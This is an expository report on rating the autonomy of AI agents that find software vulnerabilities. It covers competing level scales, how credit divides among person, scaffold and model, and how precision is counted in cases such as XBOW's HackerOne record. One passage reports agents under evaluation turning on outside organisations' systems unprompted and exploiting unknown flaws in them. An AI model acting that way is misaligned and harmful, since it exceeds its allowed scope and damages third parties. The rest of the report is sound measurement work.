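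CLASP also scores six abilities: planning, tool use, memory, reasoning, perception and reflection. Khurana and Jain applied it to 21 published works. The five best agents all scored above average for planning and reasoning, and agents with many tools but little planning did poorly. This suggests that planning and reasoning matter, but doesn't prove it, because the systems are few and differ in many other ways.

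For comparisons that need a single number, they propose a closed-loop capability score, which is efficacy multiplied by efficiency. Efficacy is a weighted sum of three quantities: the share of targets for which the system produces a patch that passes the tests, the share of those patches that are truly correct, and the time saved against a budget. Efficiency compares the level of each ability the agent used (*d*) with the level the task required (*r*). An agent below the required level gets *d*/*r*, while one above it gets exp(−*β*(*d* − *r*)), where *β* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose fixing Greeter takes planning at level 2, and *β* is ln 2, the value they suggest for planning. An agent that plans at level 1 gets 0.5, one at level 2 gets 1, and one at level 4 gets 0.25. The formula doesn't count human help, so a supervised system and an independent one can have the same score.

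### Whether human review lowers the level

Companies often have people read an agent's reports before sending them to anyone outside. The staff of XBOW, whose agent topped the leaderboard of the bug bounty platform HackerOne in 2025, did this. Mayoral-Vilches argues that such a system is not fully autonomous. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous system deals with whatever it meets without a mandatory human gate.
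2. Sending the report is part of the job.
3. A person who can stop a report helps to decide the outcome, even if the review takes place after the run.
4. Any such veto therefore rules out Level 5, and a system that cannot proceed without a human click is at Level 3 at most.

He does not state the premise about sending the report, but the argument needs it. Lbath and colleagues draw the boundary of the job elsewhere:

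1. A level describes the work left to a person within one task.
2. The task of discovery ends when the system delivers its findings.
3. Somebody has to check those findings anyway, because otherwise nobody would know how many are correct.
4. A check after delivery therefore measures correctness and leaves the autonomy level unchanged.

Mayoral-Vilches's rule about vetoes is too broad. Greeter's maintainer can also reject a report, so if every veto counts, no system that reports to maintainers can reach Level 5. A human researcher whose employer reads her reports would not be autonomous either. He partly accepts this, since he expects that Level 5 may remain theoretical. The cap at Level 3 is harder to defend. XBOW said that its staff reviewed the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. If HackerOne dropped that policy, the cap would no longer apply, even if the software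 stayed the same. Mayoral-Vilches also applies the cap inconsistently, as he places XBOW at "Levels 3-4".

His practical worry is more convincing. A customer who reads "fully autonomous" may cut staff who are still needed to check the tool's reports.

The argument of Lbath and colleagues has a different weakness. It works only if the success rate covers everything the system delivered, including the reports that people discarded. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 reports are real. Its precision is 40%, which is C0, so its A4 does not count. If reviewers discard 50 of the false reports and send the rest, the recipients confirm 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the system appears to be at A4·C1. The reviewers have raised its apparent correctness and, because of the C1 rule, its apparent autonomy level.

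Lbath and colleagues define correctness by the judgement of whoever receives the results, which allows this mistake. Rating each task separately also helps prevent it. Reviewers who remove false reports are doing validation, so the system may deserve A4 for discovery and a lower level for validation. Lbath and colleagues flag the XBOW case and note that without it, the first A4 result for discovery and validation would date from August 2025 instead of June.

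XBOW's agent checks suspected flaws with validators, such as a script that opens a page in a browser to see whether the flaw triggers. Mayoral-Vilches dismisses validators as scripted tests that reduce false alarms but cannot settle unfamiliar cases. That may be right, but they still reduce the work left to people, because nobody has to read the false reports they remove.

The rule of Lbath and colleagues is better for comparing systems, provided that the success rate includes discarded reports. It would help if developers also published how many reports their reviewers stopped. A reviewer who stops one report in 200 contributes much less than one who stops half of them, although both have a veto. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve actions without much care. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to succeed poses much the same risk as one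 that needs none.

### Designs and demonstrated results

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. A developer can take one agent, with the same model and tools, and make it consult its user constantly or never. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026), for example, announces a security model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. One advantage of basing levels on design is that people can know an agent's level before it runs. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Like a Level 4 car's rating, a certificate would apply only in a particular setting, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or environment.

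Lbath and colleagues reject this basis because it puts the same model at several levels. They instead rate systems by what they have been shown to do on real targets. An incident in July 2026 supports their choice. Agents under evaluation at OpenAI turned to other organisations' systems without human direction and, over days to weeks, found and exploited unknown flaws in them. Lbath and colleagues rate this as A5·C1, whereas a level based on the evaluators' intentions would have been far too low.

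Demonstrated results also have drawbacks as a basis for classification. They depend on what organisations choose to publish, and a system may have abilities that no one has demonstrated. A single well-documented success can also place a system at a level it seldom reaches in ordinary use.

Feng and colleagues suggest a test between the two approaches, called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it gets L5. If not, a person begins to help, first only with approvals, then with advice and so on, until the agent succeeds. Its level depends on the least help it needed. Testing a single agent could take five rounds, so the evaluators may start from their best guess of its level. The test also doesn't fully separate ability from design, because an agent built to wait for approval would fail the first round however capable it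 was.

The demonstrated result is what matters for claims about who found a flaw, because those claims are about past events. A company deciding what to let an agent do next week also needs to know how the agent is designed.

### The same flaw with four kinds of help

Suppose an agent finds Greeter's missing length check and proves it with a long name, but does not write a patch. In four versions of the story, a person names the file to search, restarts a stuck run, discards half of the agent's reports, or only picks the project. Applying the four scales' definitions gives these levels:

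| What the person does | Lbath and colleagues (discovery) | Feng and colleagues | Mayoral-Vilches | CLASP (exploitation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the file | A3 or A4 | L5 | Level 3 | 2 |
| Restarts a stuck run | A3 | L4 | Level 3 | 2 |
| Discards half of the reports | A4, or no level that counts | L4 or L5 | Level 3 | 2 |
| Only picks the project | A4 | L5 | Level 3 | 2 |

The last two columns do not change, because the agent performs the same functions to the same depth each time. Mayoral-Vilches's levels would differ if the agent also fixed the flaw. The agent could then reach Level 4 when the person only picks the project, but it would stay at Level 3 if a review were required.

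The A-scale is hardest to apply when a person names the file. If the file is just the target, the agent can still reach A4. If a person first reads each project and hands over only the suspicious file, that person is preparing every target, so the rating is A3. If the person points to the line that copies the name, the agent is validating a candidate rather than discovering one. Such hints can make a large difference. Khurana and Jain cite an experiment in which an agent's success at exploiting known flaws rose from 7% to 87% once it received the public description of each flaw. Feng and colleagues' scale doesn't capture this kind of help, because they count the user's opening request as the start of the work and not as involvement in it.

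Restarting an agent that got stuck is A3 by definition. A restart after the computer lost power should not count against the agent, although Lbath and colleagues do not discuss that case. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a stuck agent is at L4 because its user has to resolve a failure.

If a person discards half of an agent's reports because they are false, at most half of its results are correct. That is less than "most", so the agent's level doesn't count. If the discarded reports were correct but trivial, the agent stays at A4. In Feng and colleagues' classification, the level depends on whether the agent waits for approval (L4) or finishes its work and leaves the reports for someone to read (L5).

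In the last version, the human only picks the project. Feng and colleagues give this agent the highest level on their scale, while Lbath and colleagues reserve their highest level for agents that choose their own targets.

None of the scales measures how much work the help involved, so a run that needed one restart in a month and one that needed a restart every hour are both at A3.

### How reliably raters apply the A-scale

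Lbath and colleagues used AI agents to search the published evidence and propose levels, then compared the proposals with their own judgement. The main comparison covered 16 cells, one for each combination of the four tasks and four access tiers.

In the first round, two of the authors scored the 16 cells and agreed with the AI pipeline on the autonomy level of 10 (63%). After seeing the disagreements, they wrote down their scoring preferences, such as requiring further evidence before a small or anecdotal result can set a level. The pipeline then rescored everything under these rules. In the second round, the authors agreed with it on the highest level in 15 of the 16 cells (94%) and on 107 of the 119 individual results that they kept (90%). The pipeline had also assigned a correctness category to 94 results, and the authors confirmed both the level and the category for 82 of them. The other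 12 were off by at most one level and one category.

The rise from 63% to 94% shows that the bare definitions left a lot open to interpretation and that more detailed rules settled most of it. But the second round was a weaker test. In the first round, the authors scored the cells themselves, while in the second they reviewed levels that the pipeline had already assigned under rules based on their own preferences. People are more likely to accept an answer they are checking than to reach the same answer independently.

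The two authors agreed with each other on 88% of the results that both had rated. This corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two published figures imply chance agreement of roughly 30%, so the raters achieved about five sixths of the possible improvement over chance. That is good for a scale with so many borderline cases, but both raters helped to write the scale, and Lbath and colleagues report no test with outsiders. Someone who has only the table of levels may do no better than the pipeline did in the first round.

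Khurana and Jain had a similar experience with CLASP. Two researchers scored ten papers independently and reached a kappa of 0.73, which rose to 0.82 after they discussed their differences and updated the instructions. Khurana and Jain call these figures provisional. Their kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it is not directly comparable with that of Lbath and colleagues. Neither Mayoral-Vilches nor Feng and colleagues tested whether two people would assign the same levels.

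### The laboratories' cyber thresholds

The companies that build the most capable models have their own thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. Some definitions include autonomy, but the purpose of the thresholds is to determine which safeguards a model needs before release, according to Lbath and colleagues. They also report that each company assesses the thresholds mostly through its own evaluations.

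OpenAI's threshold is part of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that a model is at the Critical level if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out exploits for them "without a person guiding each step". Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, paraphrases the condition as finding and exploiting flaws "independently", which sounds stricter than OpenAI's own wording. An agent at A1 or A2 would not meet OpenAI's condition, because a person performs or specifies the steps, but an A3 agent that a person sometimes has to rescue could. The evidence for Astra does not show which A-level it reached. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*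 (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel during "expert-led testing", which could mean that experts only chose the targets or that they steered every run.

Because of the rating, OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026). Two weeks before the rating, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had announced stronger monitoring and security, citing preliminary evidence about Astra and the July incident. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead and that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the definition of Critical may change. By November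 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for each phase: isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

In 2025, Feng and colleagues examined the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both used the ability to autonomously complete certain multi-step tasks, such as AI research or earning money, as a risk threshold. Anthropic's policy also classed systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing significantly higher risk. Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026, so this description may be out of date.

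Feng and colleagues object to such pass-or-fail thresholds. An agent that completes a dangerous task alone crosses the threshold, while one that stops for a single approval does not, even though any user could give that approval. OpenAI's wording partly avoids this problem because a model can be Critical without being completely independent.

A model's A-level can therefore differ from the threshold it has reached. Agents reached A4 for discovery in 2025, more than a year before OpenAI rated any model Critical. A search of one ordinary program can be rated A4 if most of its reports are valid, whereas Critical requires the ability to break into many well-defended systems. A company can also decide that a model has crossed a threshold, and restrict it, before anyone publishes a flaw the model found.

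## How much of a finding is due to the person, the scaffold and the model

"AI found a flaw in Greeter" can describe two very different achievements. Someone may have shown a model the few lines that copy the name and asked whether they were safe, or the model may have searched a large collection of programs and picked out those lines itself. A search is pointed if a person or tool has already picked out the code, and unpointed if the model has to look through everything.

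Searching a whole codebase is harder than checking a file someone has picked out, partly because there are many more chances to be wrong. Suppose a model flags every faulty file and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. If someone shows it only faulty files, it is always right. But if it searches a codebase of 35,000 files, 35 of which are faulty, it produces about 385 warnings, and about 350 of them are false.

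### The dispute over small models

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected organisations, had found flaws that everyone else had missed, including a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE replied that much smaller models could recognise the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes cutting the faulty function out of FreeBSD, telling eight models which value in it came from the network, and asking them to assess it. All eight spotted the flaw, including an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model explained it fully, but another classed the code as robust. Fort concluded that the advantage in this field comes from the system around the model.

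Critics objected that choosing the function was most of the search. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared Fort's test to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw. Fort had acknowledged that he was not testing searches of whole codebases, but he argued that a good scaffold would narrow the search to the right function.

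A more damaging problem appeared when a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the faulty code every time, but three of them also reported one in the repaired code every time. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six runs. If a model reports a flaw in both versions, its answer doesn't show whether the code is faulty, so a success in Fort's original test means little by itself.

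*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the code analysis company Semgrep, tests how much it helps to point a model at the faulty function. Semgrep gave five models a simple prompt and ran each one eight times on the whole file and eight times on the faulty function alone. With the whole FreeBSD file, Claude Opus 4.6 never put the right flaw first, although in seven runs it reached the right function after starting elsewhere. With the function alone, it identified the flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight runs. GPT-5.4 rose from two successful runs to eight, and Qwen 3.6-plus from none to six. Even within one file, the choice of function made a great difference to both large and small models.

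The set-up can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. But according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, it reproduced the flaw in all three runs by another company, Vidoc, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

Fort next searched without telling the model where to look. The simple scanner described in *System Over Model* sent every file of the FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, to OpenAI's small model gpt-5.4-nano. For each file, the model wrote a briefing, looked for flaws and reviewed its findings several times. The scan took ten hours, and all of the weekend's experiments cost less than $100. Hundreds of candidates passed the model's own review. Fort used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones more closely. Several were real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years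 old whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing.

This result answers the objection that small models find flaws only when somebody shows them where to look. It does not show that they can do what Mythos Preview did. Nobody checked most of the candidates, so the scanner's precision is unknown, and the coding assistants may have used much stronger models. Fort also admits that the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system found.

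The scanner shows that a scaffold can reduce false positives. Without it, GPT-OSS-20b reported a flaw in the repaired function in all three runs. Inside the scanner, which gave the model the whole file and made it review its findings, it reported no flaw in that function in any of three runs. It still found the real flaw in two out of three runs.

Others put more weight on the model. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that stronger models found more vulnerabilities in the company's search of the Linux kernel. Cloudflare says its approach centres on the scaffold, but it uses whichever frontier model is currently best for the job. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an outside review of the public evidence, concludes that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Unlike Epoch AI, most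 of the participants have a product to sell. AISLE sells a system, OpenAI sells models, and Semgrep sells tools that pick out suspicious code, a step it recommends taking before calling a model.

### What people chose in three discoveries

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan found a new flaw in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3, without a scaffold or tools. He was studying ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network, and had already found one flaw there by hand. He explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* how he used that known flaw to test the model.

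Heelan gave the model a lot of direction. He selected about 3,300 lines of code, including everything needed to understand the known flaw. He explained how ksmbd works and told the model to look for one type of error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and gave 28 false alarms (his counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off). An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, found the flaw 3 times.

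He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, covering all the commands that ksmbd handles, and it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. If runs are independent, a researcher who does ten runs has a 57% chance of seeing the flaw at least once with the shorter code, but only 10% with the longer code. More runs can make up for this, but they also produce more reports to read.

Heelan noticed that one of the reports from the longer code described a flaw he hadn't known about. It closely resembled the known flaw, with the same type of error affecting the same piece of data, so his instructions pointed towards it. The model still contributed substantially by working out how two simultaneous connections could interfere with each other, and its explanation made Heelan realise that his proposed fix for the known flaw was inadequate. He puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, so somebody with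 his knowledge had to recognise the good report.

The person's and the tool's contributions are easier to separate in the Copy Fail discovery. Copy Fail, a serious flaw, had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, reported it in March 2026 after using Xint Code, Theori's AI tool for analysing source code. The Xint Code team calls the discovery "AI-assisted". Lee suspected that there might be a neglected class of flaws in how ordinary programs pass file data to the kernel's encryption code. The tool then examined the whole encryption subsystem in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious flaw it found.

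Antiy's *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration* traces Lee's idea to his experience in a Linux kernel hacking competition. The hour of scanning does not include the time he spent gaining that experience. Some descriptions leave out Lee's part. The subheading of The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* describes Xint Code pointing a language model at the kernel for "about an hour", and Theori's advertising for the tool mentions "one operator prompt, no harnessing". By contrast, the headline of a 2026 Infosecurity Magazine report attributes the discovery to a researcher equipped with AI.

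The kernel has more than 30 million lines, so choosing one subsystem ruled out most of the code. That choice may not have been essential, because a tool that can scan a subsystem in an hour could also scan the others. Two more scans would help show how much Lee's idea mattered: one of the same subsystem by somebody who didn't know the idea, and one of the whole kernel.

In the third discovery, the AI models supplied the expertise that usually comes from the person. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a flaw in a WordPress plugin within six hours. The plugin had more than 40,000 active installations, and the flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. An outside organisation confirmed the flaw 24 hours after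 he submitted it, and it received a CVE number.

Otto decided that the target should be popular enough to matter but less closely studied than Linux. Google's Gemini suggested plugins that manage files, and he chose one. He installed it and searched its code for a term the AI had given him, without knowing what the term meant.

This is close to A1, where the system only gives advice, yet most of the expertise came from the models. An autonomy level therefore does not indicate how much of the knowledge behind a finding came from the AI. Otto's success is also weak evidence of how often such attempts work, since a reporter who found nothing in six hours would probably not have written an article about it.

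### The same models with different prompts and context

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) compares 24 combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it. Each combination ran twice in DeepSec, an open-source scaffold that picks out suspicious files by pattern matching, has an agent investigate them, then has the same model recheck the findings. The scans covered about 150 files of a program that passes requests to AI models and whose flaws were not public. Another model then reviewed the surviving findings, and the pipeline tried to prove them by running the code.

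Together, the runs found 265 distinct security flaws. The best combination, which used GLM-5.3, found 160 of them in its two runs, and 38 were each found by only one combination. Repeating a run also helped, since a single run found on average between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same combination found in two.

The most precise combination used the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. Its precision was 94.5%, counting unresolved findings as false, but it found only 50 flaws per run, less than a fifth of the total. The April version, in the same agent software, found 69, but its precision was only 73.7%. The precision figures cover only findings that the models kept after rechecking. Of 1,232 reports that the models explicitly rejected, 680 described real defects, although many were duplicates of findings they had kept.

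In another experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde varied the help they gave four models. The minimal prompt asked only for a security review, while the detailed prompt added a list of flaw types and advice on avoiding false alarms. Some runs also included a code map, made with CodeQL, that showed which functions call each other and where outside data enters. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run, with the share of false reports in brackets.

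| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 80.0 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 87.0 (18.3%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 42.0 (29.4%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 (32.3%) | 21.0 (20.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

The study's main claim is that structured context helps weaker models and does almost nothing for the strongest. Weighted by severity, the gains were 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer-2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5. However, these figures combine the effects of the detailed prompt and the map. Compared with the detailed prompt alone, the map helped only Gemma, and GLM-5.1 found far fewer flaws with it. The GLM-5.1 result is uncertain because its runs with the detailed prompt alone cost about three times as much as those with the map, so the model may have done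 more work in them.

A scaffold can also provide help that a model doesn't use. In one variant, the models could look up parts of the code map on demand. GPT-5.5 did so in every batch of files, but Gemma did so in only 3 of 32 batches per run.

The figures are rough because they come from two runs per cell and one main target. In a smaller test on 21 C and C++ files with known flaws, the map helped each model find one or two more of the flaws. This result is consistent with the claim that context helps, but the differences are too small to confirm that weaker models benefit most.

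### Why the credit does not divide into shares

The table also shows that a split such as "60% model, 40% scaffold" would usually be meaningless, because the shares depend on which one changes first. GLM-5.1 found 30.5 flaws with the minimal prompt, and GPT-5.5 found 86.5 with the detailed one, a difference of 56. If the prompt changes first, it accounts for 41 of the extra flaws and the model for 15. If the model changes first, it accounts for 49.5 and the prompt for 6.5.

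Both calculations are correct, but they give different results because the prompt helps one model much more than the other. Averaging them would credit about 24 flaws to the prompt and about 32 to the model, but this is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't measure cause. The model's share also includes any effect of the different agents, since GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and GLM-5.1 ran in a much simpler agent.

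### Human knowledge inside the scaffold

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of agents based on a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters. The agents searched a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws, and the full system found all nine. The researchers then removed the pattern matching, the hand-written test inputs and the step that corrected the model's labels. Without these, the agents triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line for only two.

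Conventional pattern matching and hand-written inputs accounted for seven of the nine successes. The model was credited with one finding, which another part of the system had already made. Riegler and colleagues had also revised the scaffold through five versions while testing it on these same flaws, so much of what looks like the scaffold's contribution is work that people did before the run. They accept that the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other software, and they did not test whether a larger model could succeed without the scaffold.

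A program can also write the scaffold. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentFlow, which changes the agents' roles, prompts, tools and ways of communicating. It runs the new scaffold, uses signals from the target program to work out which part failed, and rewrites that part. With the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome, all of which Google confirmed. According to Riegler and colleagues, this took seven days on 192 graphics processors.

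The Chrome result shows that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, can find serious flaws in closely studied software when given a good scaffold and a lot of computing power. The result alone doesn't show how many flaws the model would have found with a simple scaffold and the same computing power. The direct evidence for the scaffold's effect comes from a benchmark of 89 general computing tasks, on which a single model's success rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. Those tasks didn't involve searching for vulnerabilities, so the range may be different for vulnerability discovery.

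A scaffold tuned on one target may work only on that target. *MetaVul* (2026) addresses this by having a program improve scaffolds on one set of code samples, then testing the best ones on unseen samples and with other models. If a scaffold still helps in these tests, its advantage is unlikely to come from memorised answers.

The value of a scaffold varies by stage. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026), a study of commercial programs supplied without source code, found that general-purpose agents discovered flaws nearly as well as specialised ones but struggled to prove the flaws were real. With added tools for examining and debugging such programs, they became competitive at that stage too.

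Experienced researchers still put a lot of their own knowledge into the search. When Bajaj and colleagues searched XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, they listed parts of the code and types of flaw, then had agents check every combination. They ran the candidates on a version of XNU that reports memory errors. They conclude that agents do better in this kind of structured workflow than when told to find flaws in a single step. But in one search of a driver, the model still found problems when part of the scaffold was missing. The researchers forgot to start the tool that turns machine code into something more readable, and the model used a more basic tool instead.

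*From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026), by a researcher at the security company Quarkslab, likewise credits the system more than the model, although a person guided the system and validated its findings. Such accounts are useful for learning what works, but they cannot separate the contributions of the person, the scaffold and the model, because the researchers did not repeat each search with only one of these changed.

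A person's hints can also make up for a weaker model. *To the Frontier and Back Again* (McIntosh, 2026) reports that frontier models, starting from an empty folder and a goal, found a new Windows flaw in 76 minutes with some human help. McIntosh then tried the same search with open-weight models. GLM succeeded unaided, but most of the others needed a hint. By then McIntosh knew what the flaw was, so he could give better hints than in the original search.

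None of these experiments varied the person. To measure the person's contribution, researchers would have to give people with different levels of skill the same model, scaffold and targets, and compare what they found.

### What a report has to state

Riegler and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes a capability figure should say which component it credits. For a discovery in real software, readers need at least the following:

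- who chose the program, how much of its code the model saw, and any hints about the type or location of the flaw
- how many runs there were, and how many reports somebody read before finding the real flaw
- the exact model and scaffold, including any patterns or test inputs that people had written in advance
- whether anyone had tuned the scaffold on the same target or already knew the answer
- what people did during the run, and who confirmed the result

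A claim that one component mattered most needs a comparison in which that component changes and everything else, including the computing budget, stays the same.

An adequate credit for the Greeter finding might read: "A researcher chose the program and gave the model the 40 lines that handle names. The model had no tools and identified the missing length check in 3 of 50 runs. The researcher read all 50 reports and confirmed the flaw by giving the program a long name."

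## Counting real findings, false alarms and missed flaws

An agent that delivers ten reports may have found ten flaws, one flaw ten times or nothing at all. Even ten real flaws may be nearly all the flaws in the software or only a small share of them. Precision is the share of reports that describe real flaws, and recall is the share of existing flaws that the agent found. On ordinary software, researchers can usually work out only precision.

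### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of delivered results that are correct, and recall is the share of existing flaws that the system found:

precision = real findings / (real findings + false alarms)

recall = flaws found / (flaws found + flaws missed)

Suppose Greeter has grown into a larger program whose only vulnerabilities are 20 that a tester planted. An agent delivers 10 reports, of which 8 describe different planted flaws and 2 are wrong. Its precision is 8/10, or 80%, and its recall is 8/20, or 40%. If it had reported only the flaw it was surest of, and been right, its precision would have been 100% but its recall only 5%. Flagging every line would have raised its recall to 100%, with very low precision.

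Nobody has the list of 20 for real software. Somebody can still check each of the 10 reports, so precision is measurable, but the number of missed flaws is unknown. Carettoni and Trummer did not count missed flaws in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, because even a long and exhaustive code review would not guarantee that they had found everything. Lbath and colleagues regard precision as a good guide to how much human review a system's results still need.

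Strictly, the "false positive rate" is the share of harmless items that a tool wrongly flags, so computing it requires a count of the harmless items the tool did not flag. Security researchers often use the term for the share of reports that are false, which is 1 minus precision. *Agentic Discovery and Validation of Android App Vulnerabilities* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) uses it this way, giving a rate of 5% for 3 false findings out of 60. The two rates can differ widely, because a tool that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless files can still produce mostly false warnings when few files are faulty.

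### Who decides that a finding is real

Lbath and colleagues accept the verdict of a maintainer, a vendor or an independent reviewer. These judges have different knowledge and different reasons to confirm or reject a finding.

Maintainers know what their program is supposed to do, and they have little reason to approve a false report that would only make work for them. Radare2 is a tool for analysing compiled programs. Its maintainer, who writes as pancake, describes in *Myths in R2Land* (2026) testing all 372 reports received from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects and spotting no false positives. Each report came with a crash log and a way to reproduce the problem. This is good evidence that the 372 bugs are real, but not that an attacker could exploit every one. By contrast, only about 5% of the reports that curl received in 2025 turned out to be valid, according to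 Lbath and colleagues.

A vendor or website owner judges a report against its own policy, and may reject a real flaw because it is in someone else's component. An independent reviewer can apply one standard to several tools, as did the firms that confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings from Mythos Preview, but usually knows less about how people use the program. The people who built the tool are the weakest judges because, even if they are honest and careful, they hope for a particular answer.

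*MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search mobile apps, separates four layers of evidence. An automatic probe detects that something went wrong in a run, the researchers attribute the run to a particular vulnerability, a person triages the finding, and a maintainer or a public record confirms it. If a report gives only a number of "findings", that number could refer to any of these layers.

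### What counts as one finding

Even judges who agree on the facts can arrive at different totals. Suppose an agent delivers these ten reports on Greeter:

- four describe different vulnerabilities that were new to the maintainer
- two describe one of those four again, from another angle
- one describes a vulnerability that the maintainer already knew about
- one describes a harmless bug, which misprints names with accents
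- one complains that Greeter displays visitors' names on a public screen, which is what its owner wants
- one is simply wrong

Nine of the ten reports describe the program's behaviour accurately, seven describe a vulnerability, and only four describe a separate vulnerability that the maintainer did not already know about. So someone could truthfully publish the agent's success rate as 90%, 70% or 40%.

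Repeat findings of the same flaw can make up most of a total. In *MobileCybench*, 19 runs on the app audiobookshelf set off a probe. Together they triggered three distinct vulnerabilities, and 18 of the runs triggered the same one.

### XBOW's record on HackerOne

XBOW's agent reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025. HackerOne's customers judge the reports, so the record is an external test of the agent, and XBOW published enough of it for others to recalculate the results. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the agent had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, whose status at the time was as follows.

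| Status | Reports | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The company fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The company acknowledged the flaw but mostly had not gone on to fix it |
| Duplicate | 208 | Somebody had already reported the flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The company did not treat the report as a flaw it needed to fix |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report was invalid or out of place; XBOW's own staff withdrew most of these |
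| New or pending | 158 | The company had not reached a verdict |

The statuses add up to 1,044 reports, slightly fewer than the stated total. Excluding new and pending reports leaves 886. Lbath and colleagues call these "closed" and say that companies judged 72% of them to be genuine, although many of the flaws were still waiting for a fix. The 72% matches the 641 reports marked resolved, triaged or duplicate. Counting the duplicates as genuine assumes that the reports they repeated were genuine.

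Other questions about the same record have quite different answers.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the judged reports described a real flaw? | 641 / 886 | 72% |
| How many of the judged reports described a real flaw that nobody had reported before? | 433 / 886 | 49% |
| How many of all the reports had led to a fix by June 2025? | 130 / 1,060 | 12% |
| How many of the agent's findings were real before staff reviewed them? | Needs the number that staff held back | Unknown |
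| How many of the flaws in these companies' systems did the agent find? | Needs the number it missed | Unknown |

The 12% is a poor measure of accuracy because it depends on how quickly companies fix reported flaws, and it would have risen as they worked through the backlog. Most of the triaged reports had gone to programs that accept reports but did not go on to fix the flaws in these cases.

The 72% could be too low, because XBOW says that many of the informative reports went to companies whose policies exclude certain types of flaw or flaws in other firms' software. If all 209 informative reports described real flaws, the share would be 96%. The 72% could also be too high, because staff reviewed every report before submission and XBOW does not say how many they held back. They would have had to hold back about 400 false reports for the agent's true precision to fall to 50%, the boundary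 between C0 and C1 on Lbath and colleagues' scale. That seems like a lot compared with 1,060 submissions, but nothing published rules it out.

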